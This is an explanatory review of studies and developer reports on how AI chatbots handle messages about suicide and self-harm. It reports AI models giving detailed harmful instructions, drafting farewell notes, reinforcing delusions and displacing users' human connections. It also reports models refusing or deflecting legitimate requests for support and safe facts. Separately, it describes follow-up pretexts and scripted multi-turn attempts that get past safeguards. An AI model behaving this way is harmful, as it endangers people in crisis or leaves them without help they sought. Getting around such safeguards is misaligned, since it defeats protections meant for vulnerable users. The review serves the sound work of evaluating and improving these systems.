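GPT-5 came closest to the clinicians' risk ranking, giving fewer direct answers at each higher risk level. Its successors did worse on the high-risk questions, with direct-answer rates of 78.8% for GPT-5.1 and 56.2% for GPT-5.2, compared with 33.6% for GPT-5. GPT-5.1's rate was about the same as ChatGPT's in 2024, although a human coder and an LLM judge may classify direct answers differently. DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi almost never answered high-risk questions directly, but they also withheld many answers that the clinicians considered safe.

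These percentages are less precise than they look. The high-risk level has only five questions, so if a model goes from never answering one of them directly to always doing so, its percentage rises by 20 points. GPT-5.1's 14% at the highest level comes almost entirely from one question, which it answered directly in 81 of 100 runs. Running a question 100 times shows how consistently a model handles that question, but not how it would handle a similar one outside the test.

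A direct answer isn't always harmful. The clinicians rated what could happen if someone misused the answer, and most people who ask some of these questions have ordinary reasons. An indirect answer can still be unsafe, since a person looking for support may get only a generic suggestion to talk to someone. Stamatis and colleagues accept that directness is "not by itself a safety measure" and suggest that clinicians next grade whether the answers were appropriate.

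Four of the six authors, including the lead author, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash and competes with the other assistants in the table. The US National Institute of Mental Health funded the original study, according to The Standard. Ash gave by far the fewest direct answers, but that doesn't necessarily make it the safest, because it answered only 5% of the very low-risk questions. A system like this might respond to a question about how many Americans die by suicide each year by asking why the user wants to know. That could be good practice in a mental health app, but it would frustrate a student using a general-purpose assistant for an essay.

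Stamatis and colleagues also ran a test that comes closer to measuring harm. They took ten prompts about suicide and self-harm from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and had an LLM judge whether each reply was potentially harmful. GPT-5 gave such replies 12% of the time, GPT-5.2 29% and GPT-5.1 44%. The three models ranked in the same order for direct answers to high-risk questions. The rates for the other three general-purpose models ranged from 8% to 13%, and the rate for Ash was 0.4%.

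The researchers then sent a short follow-up giving an innocent-sounding reason for the request. Kimi K2's rate rose from 13% to 58% and Ash's from 0.4% to 10%, while GPT-5.2's fell slightly.

### Messages from people in distress

People in distress write longer messages than the short, clear questions researchers usually test, and often don't ask anything. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) collected about 239,000 such messages from 12 public datasets, including counselling transcripts, support forums and synthetic conversations. They drew a test set of 2,046 messages from this collection.

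The researchers worked with psychologists, mental health practitioners and people with lived experience to define six kinds of crisis: suicidal ideation, self-harm, acute anxiety, thoughts of violence, drug or alcohol problems (including withdrawal), and dangerous risk-taking. A seventh label covered messages that showed no crisis. Four experts applied these labels to a separate sample of 206 messages and agreed only moderately, with an average kappa of 0.55 (0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They disagreed most about where an anxiety crisis begins. GPT-4o mini's labels matched the experts' labels slightly better than the experts' labels matched one another, so the researchers used the model to label the test set. It classed 60% of the messages as no crisis and 19% as suicidal ideation.

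Five models replied to every message three times. GPT-4o mini then rated each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that the experts had written for each kind of crisis. Its ratings were within one point of a human rater's in 84% of cases, while two human raters were that close to each other in 95%. GPT-4o mini was also one of the five models, but its ratings don't seem to have been biased towards its own replies, since those got the lowest average.

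The averages hide important differences because most of the messages involved no crisis. All five models scored above 4.5 out of 5, and even the worst, Grok 4 Fast, got the lowest rating for only 2.8% of its replies. When a message concerned self-harm, 17.5% of Grok's replies were harmful, compared with 4.8% for Llama 4 Scout and 1.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. For suicidal ideation, the rate was 6.4% for Grok and 0.35%, or about four replies in 1,140, for GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model.

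Many of Grok's harmful replies opened with a brief warning and then gave detailed instructions. GPT-4o mini often told people that it was sorry but couldn't provide the help they needed, then suggested a professional. The judge typically gave these replies a 3, and about 27% of GPT-4o mini's replies to suicidal ideation scored in the middle of the scale. Such a reply wouldn't help someone attempt suicide, but it could discourage them from asking for help again.

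All five models had trouble with indirect messages, in which someone asks for potentially dangerous facts without mentioning how they feel. The models often answered these as ordinary factual questions. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues observed that models did this even though they could label the same messages as signs of a crisis when asked to classify them.

The wider literature shows the same weakness. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers from January 2020 to December 2025, most of them audits of how chatbots respond when someone discloses suicide risk. Chatbots generally did well on empathy and validation. They did worst when the disclosure was ambiguous or the risk moderate, and they did not assess risk without being prompted. They gave few overtly harmful replies under ordinary conditions. No chatbot in the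 review proactively recommended limiting access to the means of suicide, which is a standard part of a safety plan.

Kelly and colleagues also found that leading proprietary models gave better replies than open-source ones, including Llama and DeepSeek. In the test by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, however, DeepSeek V3.2, whose weights anyone can download, was one of the two best models, and the proprietary Grok was the worst. How a developer trains its model for these conversations may matter more than whether it releases the weights.

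### Why models refuse, and what happens when they stop

Several of these findings show that a model can detect or even mention suicide risk and still reply badly. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) investigated why. They gave eight models 3,247 social media posts from three datasets, the largest drawn from a Reddit forum where people with suicidal thoughts support one another. An LLM judge recorded whether each reply refused to engage and checked it for 29 possible faults in five groups: inattention, bias and stigma, inaccurate information, uncritical affirmation, and claiming more certainty or authority than the model has.

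Without special instructions, the models produced at least one fault in 18% to 64% of their replies to the Reddit posts. The main problem was inattention, where the models replied but overlooked what the person had disclosed. Refusals explain only part of the fault rate. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, refused 21% to 28% of posts depending on the dataset, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 10% to 19%, but most of the other models hardly ever refused.

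The researchers then tested three changes to the instructions. In the first, they told the model what kind of content the post contained. In the second, they gave it a response protocol they had developed with clinicians, which explains how to acknowledge a disclosure, check immediate safety and direct the person to suitable support at three levels of concern. The third combined the two.

Telling the models that a post concerned suicide made them more likely to engage but didn't make their replies safer. On the Reddit posts, the share of faulty replies rose significantly in four of the eight models and fell significantly in none. GPT-4o mini's share rose from 39% to 57%. In some cases one fault replaced another. When Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, was told that posts from X concerned suicide, it overlooked fewer disclosures, but the share of its replies containing inaccurate information rose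 from 14% to 63%. The inaccuracies included irrelevant support services and advice to escalate when the post didn't warrant it.

The clinicians' protocol worked much better. Alone, it significantly reduced faulty replies in 22 of 24 combinations of model and dataset, and with the content labels it did so in all 24. The share of faulty replies to Reddit posts fell to between 1.9% and 3.3%.

#### A direction inside the model

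Goel and colleagues also looked inside the models for the source of the refusals. As a model processes text, each layer represents it as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Earlier research had found that refusal in many models depends largely on one direction in the space of activations. To find it, Goel and colleagues took the average activation for generic harmful requests and subtracted the average for harmless ones. They left out every request about suicide or self-harm.

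The resulting direction still predicted which suicidal posts a model would refuse. In random pairs of one refused and one answered post, the refused post scored higher along the direction 88% to 93% of the time for Llama and 73% to 90% of the time for Phi.

To test whether the direction caused refusals, the researchers removed it. If *h* is an activation and *d* is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the edited activation is *h* − (*h* · *d*)*d*, which removes only the component along *d*. They tested this on sets of posts chosen to include many that the model had refused. Phi's explicit refusal rate fell from between 20% and 31% to below 1%, and Llama almost stopped refusing in any form. Removing a random direction had far less effect. At least in these two small models, then, part of the mechanism for refusing dangerous requests also causes refusals when people ask for support,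 though this doesn't prove that the models mistake a disclosure for a harmful request.

Without the refusal direction, however, faulty replies increased in five of six comparisons. For Phi on the Reddit posts, they rose from 45% to 71%, and the model became less likely to mention the risk of suicide. The researchers also tried the reverse, giving Phi the clinicians' protocol and adding back the part of the refusal signal that the protocol had removed. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5%, but only 3.7% of replies had a fault. The protocol must therefore improve replies in some way other than suppressing refusal. For Llama, random changes of the same size reduced refusals about as much, so the refusal direction explains less for that model.

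The result supports the concern that blunt refusals fail people in distress, but it does not justify simply training models not to refuse. It is also limited because the protocol prescribes much the same behaviour that scores well on the list of faults, so a model that follows instructions well should score well. Goel and colleagues leave open whether a suicidal person would find those replies supportive or would seek help after reading one.

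A second study from the same group, *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), found a fault that most safety scores would miss. The researchers added one sentence about the writer's identity, such as "I'm an immigrant", to otherwise unchanged posts. Refusals and helpline referrals hardly differed between marginalised and majority identities. But Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed the immigrant writers' distress to their being immigrants in 14% of replies in one dataset and 34% in the other, although the posts made no such link. One reply treated worries about rent as worries about immigration status. A clinician-written protocol almost eliminated this fault too, though the models then took less account of identity in general.

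### Developers' own scores

Anthropic runs its own single-turn test with messages it writes itself. Some show clear danger, such as a user in crisis asking about methods. Some are harmless, such as questions about prevention research, and others are ambiguous, such as fiction and indirect expressions of distress. Anthropic leaves out the system prompt so that the test measures the model's underlying tendencies.

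On the clearly dangerous messages, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 98.6% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 98.7%, Haiku 4.5 99.3% and the older Opus 4.1 97.2%. None of the four refused more than 0.075% of the harmless requests. Anthropic published no comparable score for the ambiguous messages, where independent researchers find the most problems.

Later models did not continue this improvement. In June 2026, Anthropic reported "some regressions" in how Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm, and said that updates to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely dealt with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that these models gave somewhat more undesirable replies to single harmful requests than recent Claude models had. That result covers all harmful topics, so it may not apply to suicide. The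 safety instructions in the Claude.ai system prompt again improved the replies. GPT-5.5 also showed no improvement on OpenAI's measures of replies about self-harm, according to thezvi's *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the company's system card.

Opus 4.5 handled 1.4% of the dangerous messages badly, but like OpenAI's error rates, this figure doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Anthropic wrote the messages to cover particular situations, and real users probably send many more ambiguous messages, which the 98.6% success rate excludes.

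### What one message leaves out

A single-turn test could include the woman's remark about being a weight on everyone, or her letter giving away the dog, but not the connection between them. If the test included only the letter, an assistant that just corrected the commas would deserve full marks. Even the more realistic datasets have this problem. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues joined the user's side of longer conversations into one message, so the models didn't have to keep track of information across turns. The Reddit posts in *Risk and Refusal* come from people who had chosen to write to others on a forum about suicide.

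Testing a single reply also can't show whether safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, as ChatGPT's have done. Opus 4.5's score fell to 86% when Anthropic tested whole conversations. Single-reply tests can also make a chatbot look worse than it would over a whole conversation. A good listener may ask a question before offering a helpline, and the test could mark this as a missing referral. Kelly and colleagues found that chatbots often took several turns to refer people to crisis resources or professional help. That delay matters for someone in immediate danger, but a test that stops at the first reply would miss the later referral.

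Most of these tests also examine a model without the product around it. Stamatis and colleagues tested Ash and its competitors without system prompts, classifiers or banners, so someone using ChatGPT or Claude.ai might see a helpline next to a reply that failed the test. They also audited 20,000 real sessions with Ash, partly because tests like these can't capture how a product performs in use.

Some tests have become too easy. In the 2026 replication, all the models scored close to 100% on the parts of SimpleSafetyTests, a 2023 benchmark of plainly unsafe requests, that cover suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child abuse. Some of those same models gave potentially harmful replies to between 12% and 44% of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's prompts on suicide and self-harm. A near-perfect score on the older benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model responds safely to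 less obviously dangerous requests.

The same has happened with a published set of scripted attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards over several messages. Every model that Stamatis and colleagues tested resisted nearly all of them, although Kelly and colleagues had earlier found that such attempts easily produced problematic replies. Newer models may be harder to manipulate in general, or developers may have fixed the particular weaknesses that the scripts exposed. Testers can't distinguish between these explanations by running the same scripts again. They would need to make new attempts and change their approach when the model refuses.

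## Simulated conversations with users in crisis

With a fixed script, the tester sends the next line even if the assistant has refused or asked a question. Most multi-turn tests therefore use a second language model to play the user and write each message in response to the assistant's last one.

### How a multi-turn test works

A test based on the woman who is giving away her dog would begin with a persona, a written profile of the user. It might specify that she lives alone, has thought about suicide before, and drops hints but won't name her feelings. A language model plays her, using the profile as its instructions, and talks to the assistant being tested, which doesn't see the profile. After 20 or 30 turns, an LLM judge grades the transcript against a rubric, a written list of good and bad behaviours. Clinicians grade some of the same transcripts so researchers can check how often the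 judge's grades match theirs.

*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source test of this kind that covers only suicidal ideation. Most of the team work for Spring Health, a mental health company. The team wrote 100 personas, of whom 30 are at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium, 30 at low and 10 at no risk. They assigned most other traits at random, including age, isolation, recent triggers and willingness to disclose, so that the high-risk personas wouldn't all resemble one stereotype. They left out race and withheld the personas' names from the model playing the user, because language models tend to fall back on stereotypes when given such details.

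The simulated users needed a lot of correction. Early versions wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. Current versions write shorter messages and can leave the conversation when they expect nothing more useful from the chatbot. Many do, apparently out of frustration.

The judge doesn't give an overall score. It answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no, and each answer determines the next question. The questions cover five areas:

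- whether the chatbot notices possible risk
- whether it asks clarifying questions about that risk
- whether it guides the user to human help
- whether its manner is supportive
- whether it respects the limits of what an AI should do

In each area, the judge's questions start with the most serious failures. When it finds one, it rates that area and moves on, so it may miss other failures there. A chatbot gets the top rating only if it passes every question. An assistant that polished the woman's letter without asking how she was would do badly in the first area, even if its tone was kind.

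Testing one model takes about 200 conversations and costs around $220, so a developer can afford to repeat the test before every release. The test covers only the text of the replies, not helpline banners or human review.

Other researchers keep people in the user's role. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from the company Mpathic in which trained psychologists talk to the chatbot, following scenarios written by licensed clinicians. For *DistressBench* (2026), professionals wrote the conversations themselves. Psychologists can probably improvise believable hints better than a language model, but no team of psychologists could hold tens of thousands of conversations.

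### Transluce's 50,000 conversations

Transluce published a much larger test in August 2026. It ran more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model variants, enough for about four per user-model pair. Eight developers had released the models between May 2024 and July 2026. The simulated users were experiencing suicidal ideation, psychosis or mania, and Transluce designed many of them as difficult edge cases. Automated judges graded 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined and validated with more than 30 clinical experts.

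According to Axios, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models Transluce was testing, scanned their users' chats over a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used the patterns to make its simulated users write more like real ones. It has since released its transcripts, personas and rubrics, along with a dataset describing how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health support. This lets other researchers check the grading, but only the developers can compare the patterns with the original chats.

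The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than older models did. According to the published summary, GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions and mania in 69% to 82% of conversations, while the newest models did so in about 2% to 36%. The newest models vary so widely that a recent release date is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave.

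Transluce could test the older models only through the API, which lets software send messages directly to a model. ChatGPT users in 2024 may have had different safeguards, so real users may have seen a larger or smaller improvement than Transluce measured.

Most of the remaining problems arise when a model treats the user's situation as a practical task, for example by offering support but still writing the farewell note. Transluce grades each behaviour separately, so it counts such a reply as a success for guiding the user to help and a failure for helping the user prepare for death. Scores for helpful behaviour can therefore rise a lot while these failures persist. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" the distress behind such requests.

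The evidence is weaker for fiction than for farewell notes, and clinicians know much less about whether writing a story about suicide with a distressed user does harm. Half of the 14 behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other half are exploratory, and Transluce places creative writing about suicide in a grey area it identified during the evaluation.

Transluce also compared the APIs with the chatbot apps that most people use. Apart from showing helpline banners, the apps were not generally safer. This weakens one criticism of tests that use a bare model, because an app's reply is likely to be similar in quality to the reply in the test. There may be exceptions, since Anthropic says that the safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt improved the replies of its 2026 models.

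### Companion chatbots and assistants in the same test

For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, published in October 2026, researchers from a Singapore government agency and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested four general-purpose assistants and two companion products, Character.AI and Replika, which aren't on Transluce's list of developers. They put all six through the same conversations on the public interfaces, so the results reflect each company's own system prompts and filters. On Character.AI they tested three characters: a best friend, a therapist and a "Bully Cheerleader".

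The researchers divide a suicidal crisis into five stages: no risk, early signs, suicidal thoughts, planning and action. They tested chatbots at the suicidal thoughts and planning stages, because the response a person needs changes most between these two. Each of six personas, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow, talked to each chatbot ten times at each stage. With eight chatbots, counting each Character.AI character separately, that made 960 conversations of 20 turns.

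GPT-5.4 checked every reply for seven protective behaviours and nine harmful ones, which the researchers call red flags. The red flags include giving harmful instructions, glorifying suicide, shaming the user, minimising the risk, replacing professional care, and displacing the user's connections with other people. The researchers call a conversation with five or more red flags "high-intensity harm".

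The last column of the table adds up the three most dangerous flags at the planning stage: glorifying or normalising suicide, moving the user closer to acting, and giving instructions.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more red flags | Average red flags per conversation | Average of the three most dangerous flags, planning stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
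| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | about 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 12.0 | 4.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 12.0 | 1.3 |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% | 15.9 | 6.2 |
| Character.AI, bully | 86.7% | 17.4 | 3.7 |
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% | 15.1 | 4.1 |

The researchers put Grok in the same high-harm group as the companion apps, which fits its total number of red flags, but that total counts a reply that discourages the user from seeing friends the same as one that gives instructions. Grok's flags were mostly for displacing human connection, replacing professional care and downplaying distress. Replika had the same total as Grok but more than three times as many of the most dangerous flags at the planning stage. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.5's flags were mostly for displacing human connection, and none were for giving instructions.

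Some chatbots did better when the user had a plan, and others did worse. GPT-5.5's rate of high-intensity harm fell from 23% to 10%, and Gemini's also fell. Grok's rose from 65% to 100%, meaning that all 60 of its planning conversations had at least five red flags. Replika's average rose from 6 flags to 18. The researchers warn that the judge may score conversations more harshly when they mention suicide explicitly, but that wouldn't explain why some chatbots improved.

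Recognising the risk didn't reliably make a chatbot safer. Grok fully recognised it in 85% of conversations, but in one it told the simulated widow that her wish to die was "honest, not bad", declined to suggest a doctor and offered to talk at any hour. Claude had the fewest red flags overall, even though its rate of full recognition fell from 100% to 77% at the planning stage. Claude and GPT-5.5 both asked the simulated 13-year-old about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in their first reply.

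Companion apps listened without judgement fairly often but rarely referred anyone to help. They gave a crisis referral in 5% of conversations at the stage of suicidal thoughts and 18% at the planning stage, compared with 83% and 97% for the general-purpose assistants. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports that in an earlier study with simulated teenagers, general-purpose assistants failed to refer users to suitable resources in about 25% of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse on all five measures, including empathy.

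### Developers' own multi-turn tests

OpenAI and Anthropic published their most detailed results in late 2025, for models they have since replaced. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that work with mental health experts led to 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's desired behaviour, across several kinds of distress.

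OpenAI tested GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Its automated grader found that the updated model followed the company's guidelines 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version. Clinicians also compared the updated model's replies with those of GPT-4o, an older model, and found 52% fewer undesired answers in a sample of 630. This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on an automated grader, but OpenAI commissioned it and wrote the guidelines that defined an undesired answer.

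OpenAI had admitted that summer that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. It then built a test from long conversations based on real situations, choosing ones in which the model was likely to fail. It estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on this test. That is higher than the 91% on the other test, but the two used different conversations, so the scores don't show that ChatGPT behaved better in long conversations than in short ones.

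Single-turn tests can miss large differences between models. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.1 scored almost equally on single dangerous messages, but Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of multi-turn scenarios and Opus 4.1 in only 56%. The multi-turn grading also considers whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing, so some failures may be awkward rather than dangerous.

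Anthropic also tests whether a model can recover when a conversation is already going wrong. The model has to continue, from the middle, real conversations about mental health struggles that users shared with the company. Changing course is harder than starting well because the model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 70% of the time, compared with 36% for Opus 4.1. This test is closer to ordinary use than most because real people wrote the user's messages. But those people chose to share their conversations, and users who were content with a harmful reply may not have sent feedback.

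In 2026 OpenAI added two more kinds of test. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes an open benchmark that the company built with more than 80 licensed experts. The benchmark also covers less urgent conversations, such as those about everyday stress or supporting someone else, because most earlier tests concentrated on emergencies. OpenAI's October system card (a safety report that accompanies a model), *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has separate sections for this benchmark and for mental health tests with adversarial simulated users. Publishing both kinds of result makes it easier to see whether models that improve in emergencies get worse at ordinary support.

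### How realistic the simulated users are

All these results except the recovery test depend heavily on how the user's side of the conversation was written. Unrealistic users could make an assistant look better or worse than it is. A simulated user who states a plan in full sentences makes the danger easy to spot, while one who repeats the same hopeless thought for 20 turns may draw out replies few real users would see, because many would have closed the app by then.

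The Singapore study shows how the second problem can arise. In pilot runs of 10 to 30 turns, most conversations had settled by about turn 15, but the researchers chose 20 to capture slightly longer exchanges. A chatbot that repeats the same poor reply in the last five turns gets more red flags without doing anything new. This affects the flag counts more than the ranking, because every chatbot had 20 turns.

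It isn't obvious how to check whether simulated users are realistic. Clinicians gave VERA-MH's simulated users mixed ratings for realism. Belli and colleagues say the clinicians may have used the wrong comparison, because they know how patients talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with a chatbot.

*SimAI* (2026) tries to improve the simulated person instead of the instructions. It represents each patient as a network of events, thoughts, emotions, behaviours and physical sensations. A remark from the chatbot activates part of the network, and the language model bases the patient's answer on that part. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and, on average, rated them more authentic than those from the comparison systems. The result is encouraging for training clinicians, but an interview with a professional differs from typing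 to a chatbot alone.

Transluce's arrangement with OpenAI and Anthropic matters because patterns from real chats are probably the best available check. But these patterns describe people who already use those companies' assistants. Belli and colleagues acknowledge that their personas mainly reflect American users and values, and their test runs only in English. The Singapore personas use local languages and Singlish, so some of the chatbots' failures with them may come from misunderstanding the language. A developer whose model passes one of these tests still doesn't know how it will respond to people elsewhere.

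A simulated user also can't show whether a reply helped. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) follows simulated people over a longer period, introduces a crisis and tests whether the assistant accepts an unsupported claim that they have recovered. This can measure whether an assistant notices that something is wrong, which is useful because people who are struggling often insist that they are well. But the researchers set in advance the probabilities that determine how each simulated user recovers, so the simulation can't measure whether a reply would have helped a real person recover.

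### Judges that make the same mistakes

An LLM judge may have the same weaknesses as the assistant it grades. If neither connects a user's remark about being a burden with the letter about the dog, the judge will pass a reply that a clinician would fail. Using judges from several developers reduces the risk that one company's model favours its own replies, but it helps less if all the models learned to overlook the same hints. VERA-MH's judges agree about as well as clinicians do (0.78 after correction for chance), but their agreement wouldn't reveal hints that they all miss.

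VERA-MH compared its LLM judges with clinicians, which is a better check. Clinicians agreed with one another at 0.77, and the judges agreed with clinicians at least as closely. The judges are therefore unlikely to have misread most conversations. The agreement is weaker evidence that they catch indirect disclosures, because a judge could miss many of those and still agree with clinicians on all the easier cases.

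The Singapore study reports no comparison of GPT-5.4's labels with human ones. Six experts reviewed the rubric's definitions and largely approved them, which shows that the categories make sense but not that GPT-5.4 applies them correctly. Two experts disagreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the flag that rose most when companion apps moved from the first stage to the second. The researchers later revised the rubric in response to feedback.

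Small errors by the judge also add up over a long conversation. If a chatbot gives 20 good replies and the judge has an independent 3% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46%. Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one red flag in 46.7% of its conversations and GPT-5.5 in 48.3%, so a modest error rate could produce figures like these even if every reply were good. Random errors at that rate would almost never produce the conversations with five or more flags, so the rate of high-intensity harm is more trustworthy, unless the judge repeats the same mistake within a conversation.

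### Clinicians who disagree

Researchers check the AI judge against clinicians' ratings, but clinicians often disagree about what a good reply is. Those who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other in 71% to 77% of cases. VERA-MH's 0.77 isn't directly comparable, because it corrects for agreement by chance and OpenAI's figure doesn't.

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score a lot. If two clinicians each approve half of the replies, they will agree 50% of the time by chance, so raw agreement of 77% becomes a corrected score of (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.54. If each approves 80% of the replies, they will agree 68% of the time by chance, and the same 77% becomes 0.28. OpenAI's clinicians may therefore have agreed considerably less than VERA-MH's, but the size of the gap depends on how many replies they approved.

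Agreement was higher for VERA-MH partly because its questions are narrower. Two clinicians may disagree about whether a reply was good overall but agree that the chatbot never asked about suicide. Belli and colleagues found that breaking the rubric into separate questions made ratings more consistent, both among clinicians and between clinicians and the LLM judge. Disagreement remains about what the rubric should assess, such as whether a chatbot should always ask directly about suicide, and the team expects to revise it as professional opinion changes.

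If the same clinicians grade two models and one gets half as many bad ratings, their disagreements are unlikely to explain the whole difference. OpenAI's finding of 52% fewer undesired answers is therefore fairly strong evidence that the newer model was better by the company's standard. Its 91% score is harder to interpret on its own, because another group of clinicians might apply a different standard. For the same reason, a rise from 91% to 93% would be weak evidence of improvement.

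There is also no human score to compare with the models' results. Ryan Brewster's team, which ran the study with simulated teenagers, didn't compare the chatbots' advice with clinicians' advice, and Brewster told Science News that this made it hard to judge the quality of the chatbots' advice in general. A useful comparison would also include teachers, friends and relatives, since people would often have told them if they hadn't told a chatbot.

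### Failure rates and the choice of cases

These percentages depend on how many hard cases the researchers include, so, like the single-turn results, they aren't failure rates for ordinary use. Suppose an assistant fails in 10% of conversations with high-risk users and 2% of the others. Its overall failure rate would be 4.4% with VERA-MH's mix, in which 30% of users are at high risk, but the same assistant's rate would be 2.4% if only 5% of users were.

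*Remembering Is Not Enough* warns against using its simulated paths to recovery to estimate how common such paths are. *DistressBench* doesn't measure real-world harm, and the paper says a high score doesn't justify releasing a model as a mental health product. Its criteria were written for American crisis services, so the scores aren't evidence of safety in other countries.

Simulations are better suited to comparisons. Transluce can test an old model and a new one on the same 157 simulated users, without giving anyone in crisis the worse reply. Nobody can repeat a conversation this way with real people. A developer can also change one safeguard and rerun the test to see its effect. Researchers need to examine real conversations to learn how often failures happen in practice, so OpenAI makes a separate estimate from live traffic.

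## Audits of real conversations about suicide

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates, based on live traffic, that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of all messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal ideation or intent. The two figures cannot be converted into each other because one counts people and the other counts messages, and only the message figure includes implicit signs.

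ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% meant about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users by February. 0.15% of 900 million would be 1.35 million people, but OpenAI gave no new percentage.

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

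### How measurement error affects a rare figure

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve. Suppose a detector flags every at-risk user but also wrongly flags 1 in 500 others. If 0.15% of users are at risk, the detector will flag about 0.35%, more than twice the true share.

A developer can correct for this by having people check a sample of the flags and subtracting the false positives. But if it misjudges the rate of false positives by 0.1 percentage points, its estimate will be off by about the same amount, two-thirds of the 0.15%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for false positives, and it published no sample size, margin of error, recall or precision for the detector.

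The 0.15% could also be too low, because it covers only explicit signs. It would leave out someone like the woman who says she is a weight on everyone and later asks for help with a letter giving away her dog.

### The missing rate of bad replies

OpenAI also estimated from live traffic that the rate of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its taxonomy was 65% lower with the updated model and its surrounding safeguards than with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August 2025. It did not publish either rate.

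That omission matters most because OpenAI's 65% reduction is consistent with very different numbers of inadequate replies. If 10% of replies were inadequate before the update, 3.5% would still be inadequate after it. If the earlier rate was 1%, the new one would be 0.35%. Assuming each of the 1.2 million people received one reply counted in that rate, 42,000 people a week would still get an inadequate reply in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

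A reply can also fall short of the taxonomy without being dangerous. OpenAI doesn't separate clumsy replies from those that helped someone prepare for death, so the most serious failures may have fallen by more than 65% or by less. OpenAI also changed the model, the rerouting of conversations and the access to helplines at around the same time, so the figure can't show how much each change contributed.

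No absolute failure rate is available, but news outlets have sometimes reported one. ABC7 News reported that OpenAI admits its tools fail to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. That figure appears to come from the updated model's 91% score on OpenAI's test of deliberately difficult conversations. The score covered all the behaviour OpenAI wanted, not only referrals, and the rate in ordinary use could be far below 9%.

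### Later figures from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's newer results are also relative improvements. In May 2026, it reported that safe replies had improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. When the signs of risk were spread over several conversations, the improvement was 39% with GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. These were internal tests that imitated high-risk situations, so they add no information about live traffic.

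OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), fewer than 2% of teenagers use it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where ChatGPT suggested a break, the user took one or ended the chat within five minutes. These figures are about time spent, which is a poor guide to how often teenagers talk about suicide.

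On the same day, Common Sense Media reported that alerts to parents came late or not at all, based on tests with more than a dozen accounts. OpenAI replied that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take hours and that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media said that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The test was large enough to reveal a fault but too small to show how common it is. OpenAI could better settle the matter by publishing how many real alerts it sends and how quickly they arrive.

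Anthropic has published no comparable estimate of how many Claude users show signs of suicidal intent. Its closest figure comes from a study of emotional conversations, drawn from a random sample of about 4.46 million Claude.ai conversations in April 2025. Anthropic found that Claude resisted the user's requests in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons. For example, it refused to support self-harm or give dangerous weight-loss advice. This figure doesn't measure safety in conversations about suicide, because the study would count a conversation in which Claude missed the danger as one without resistance.

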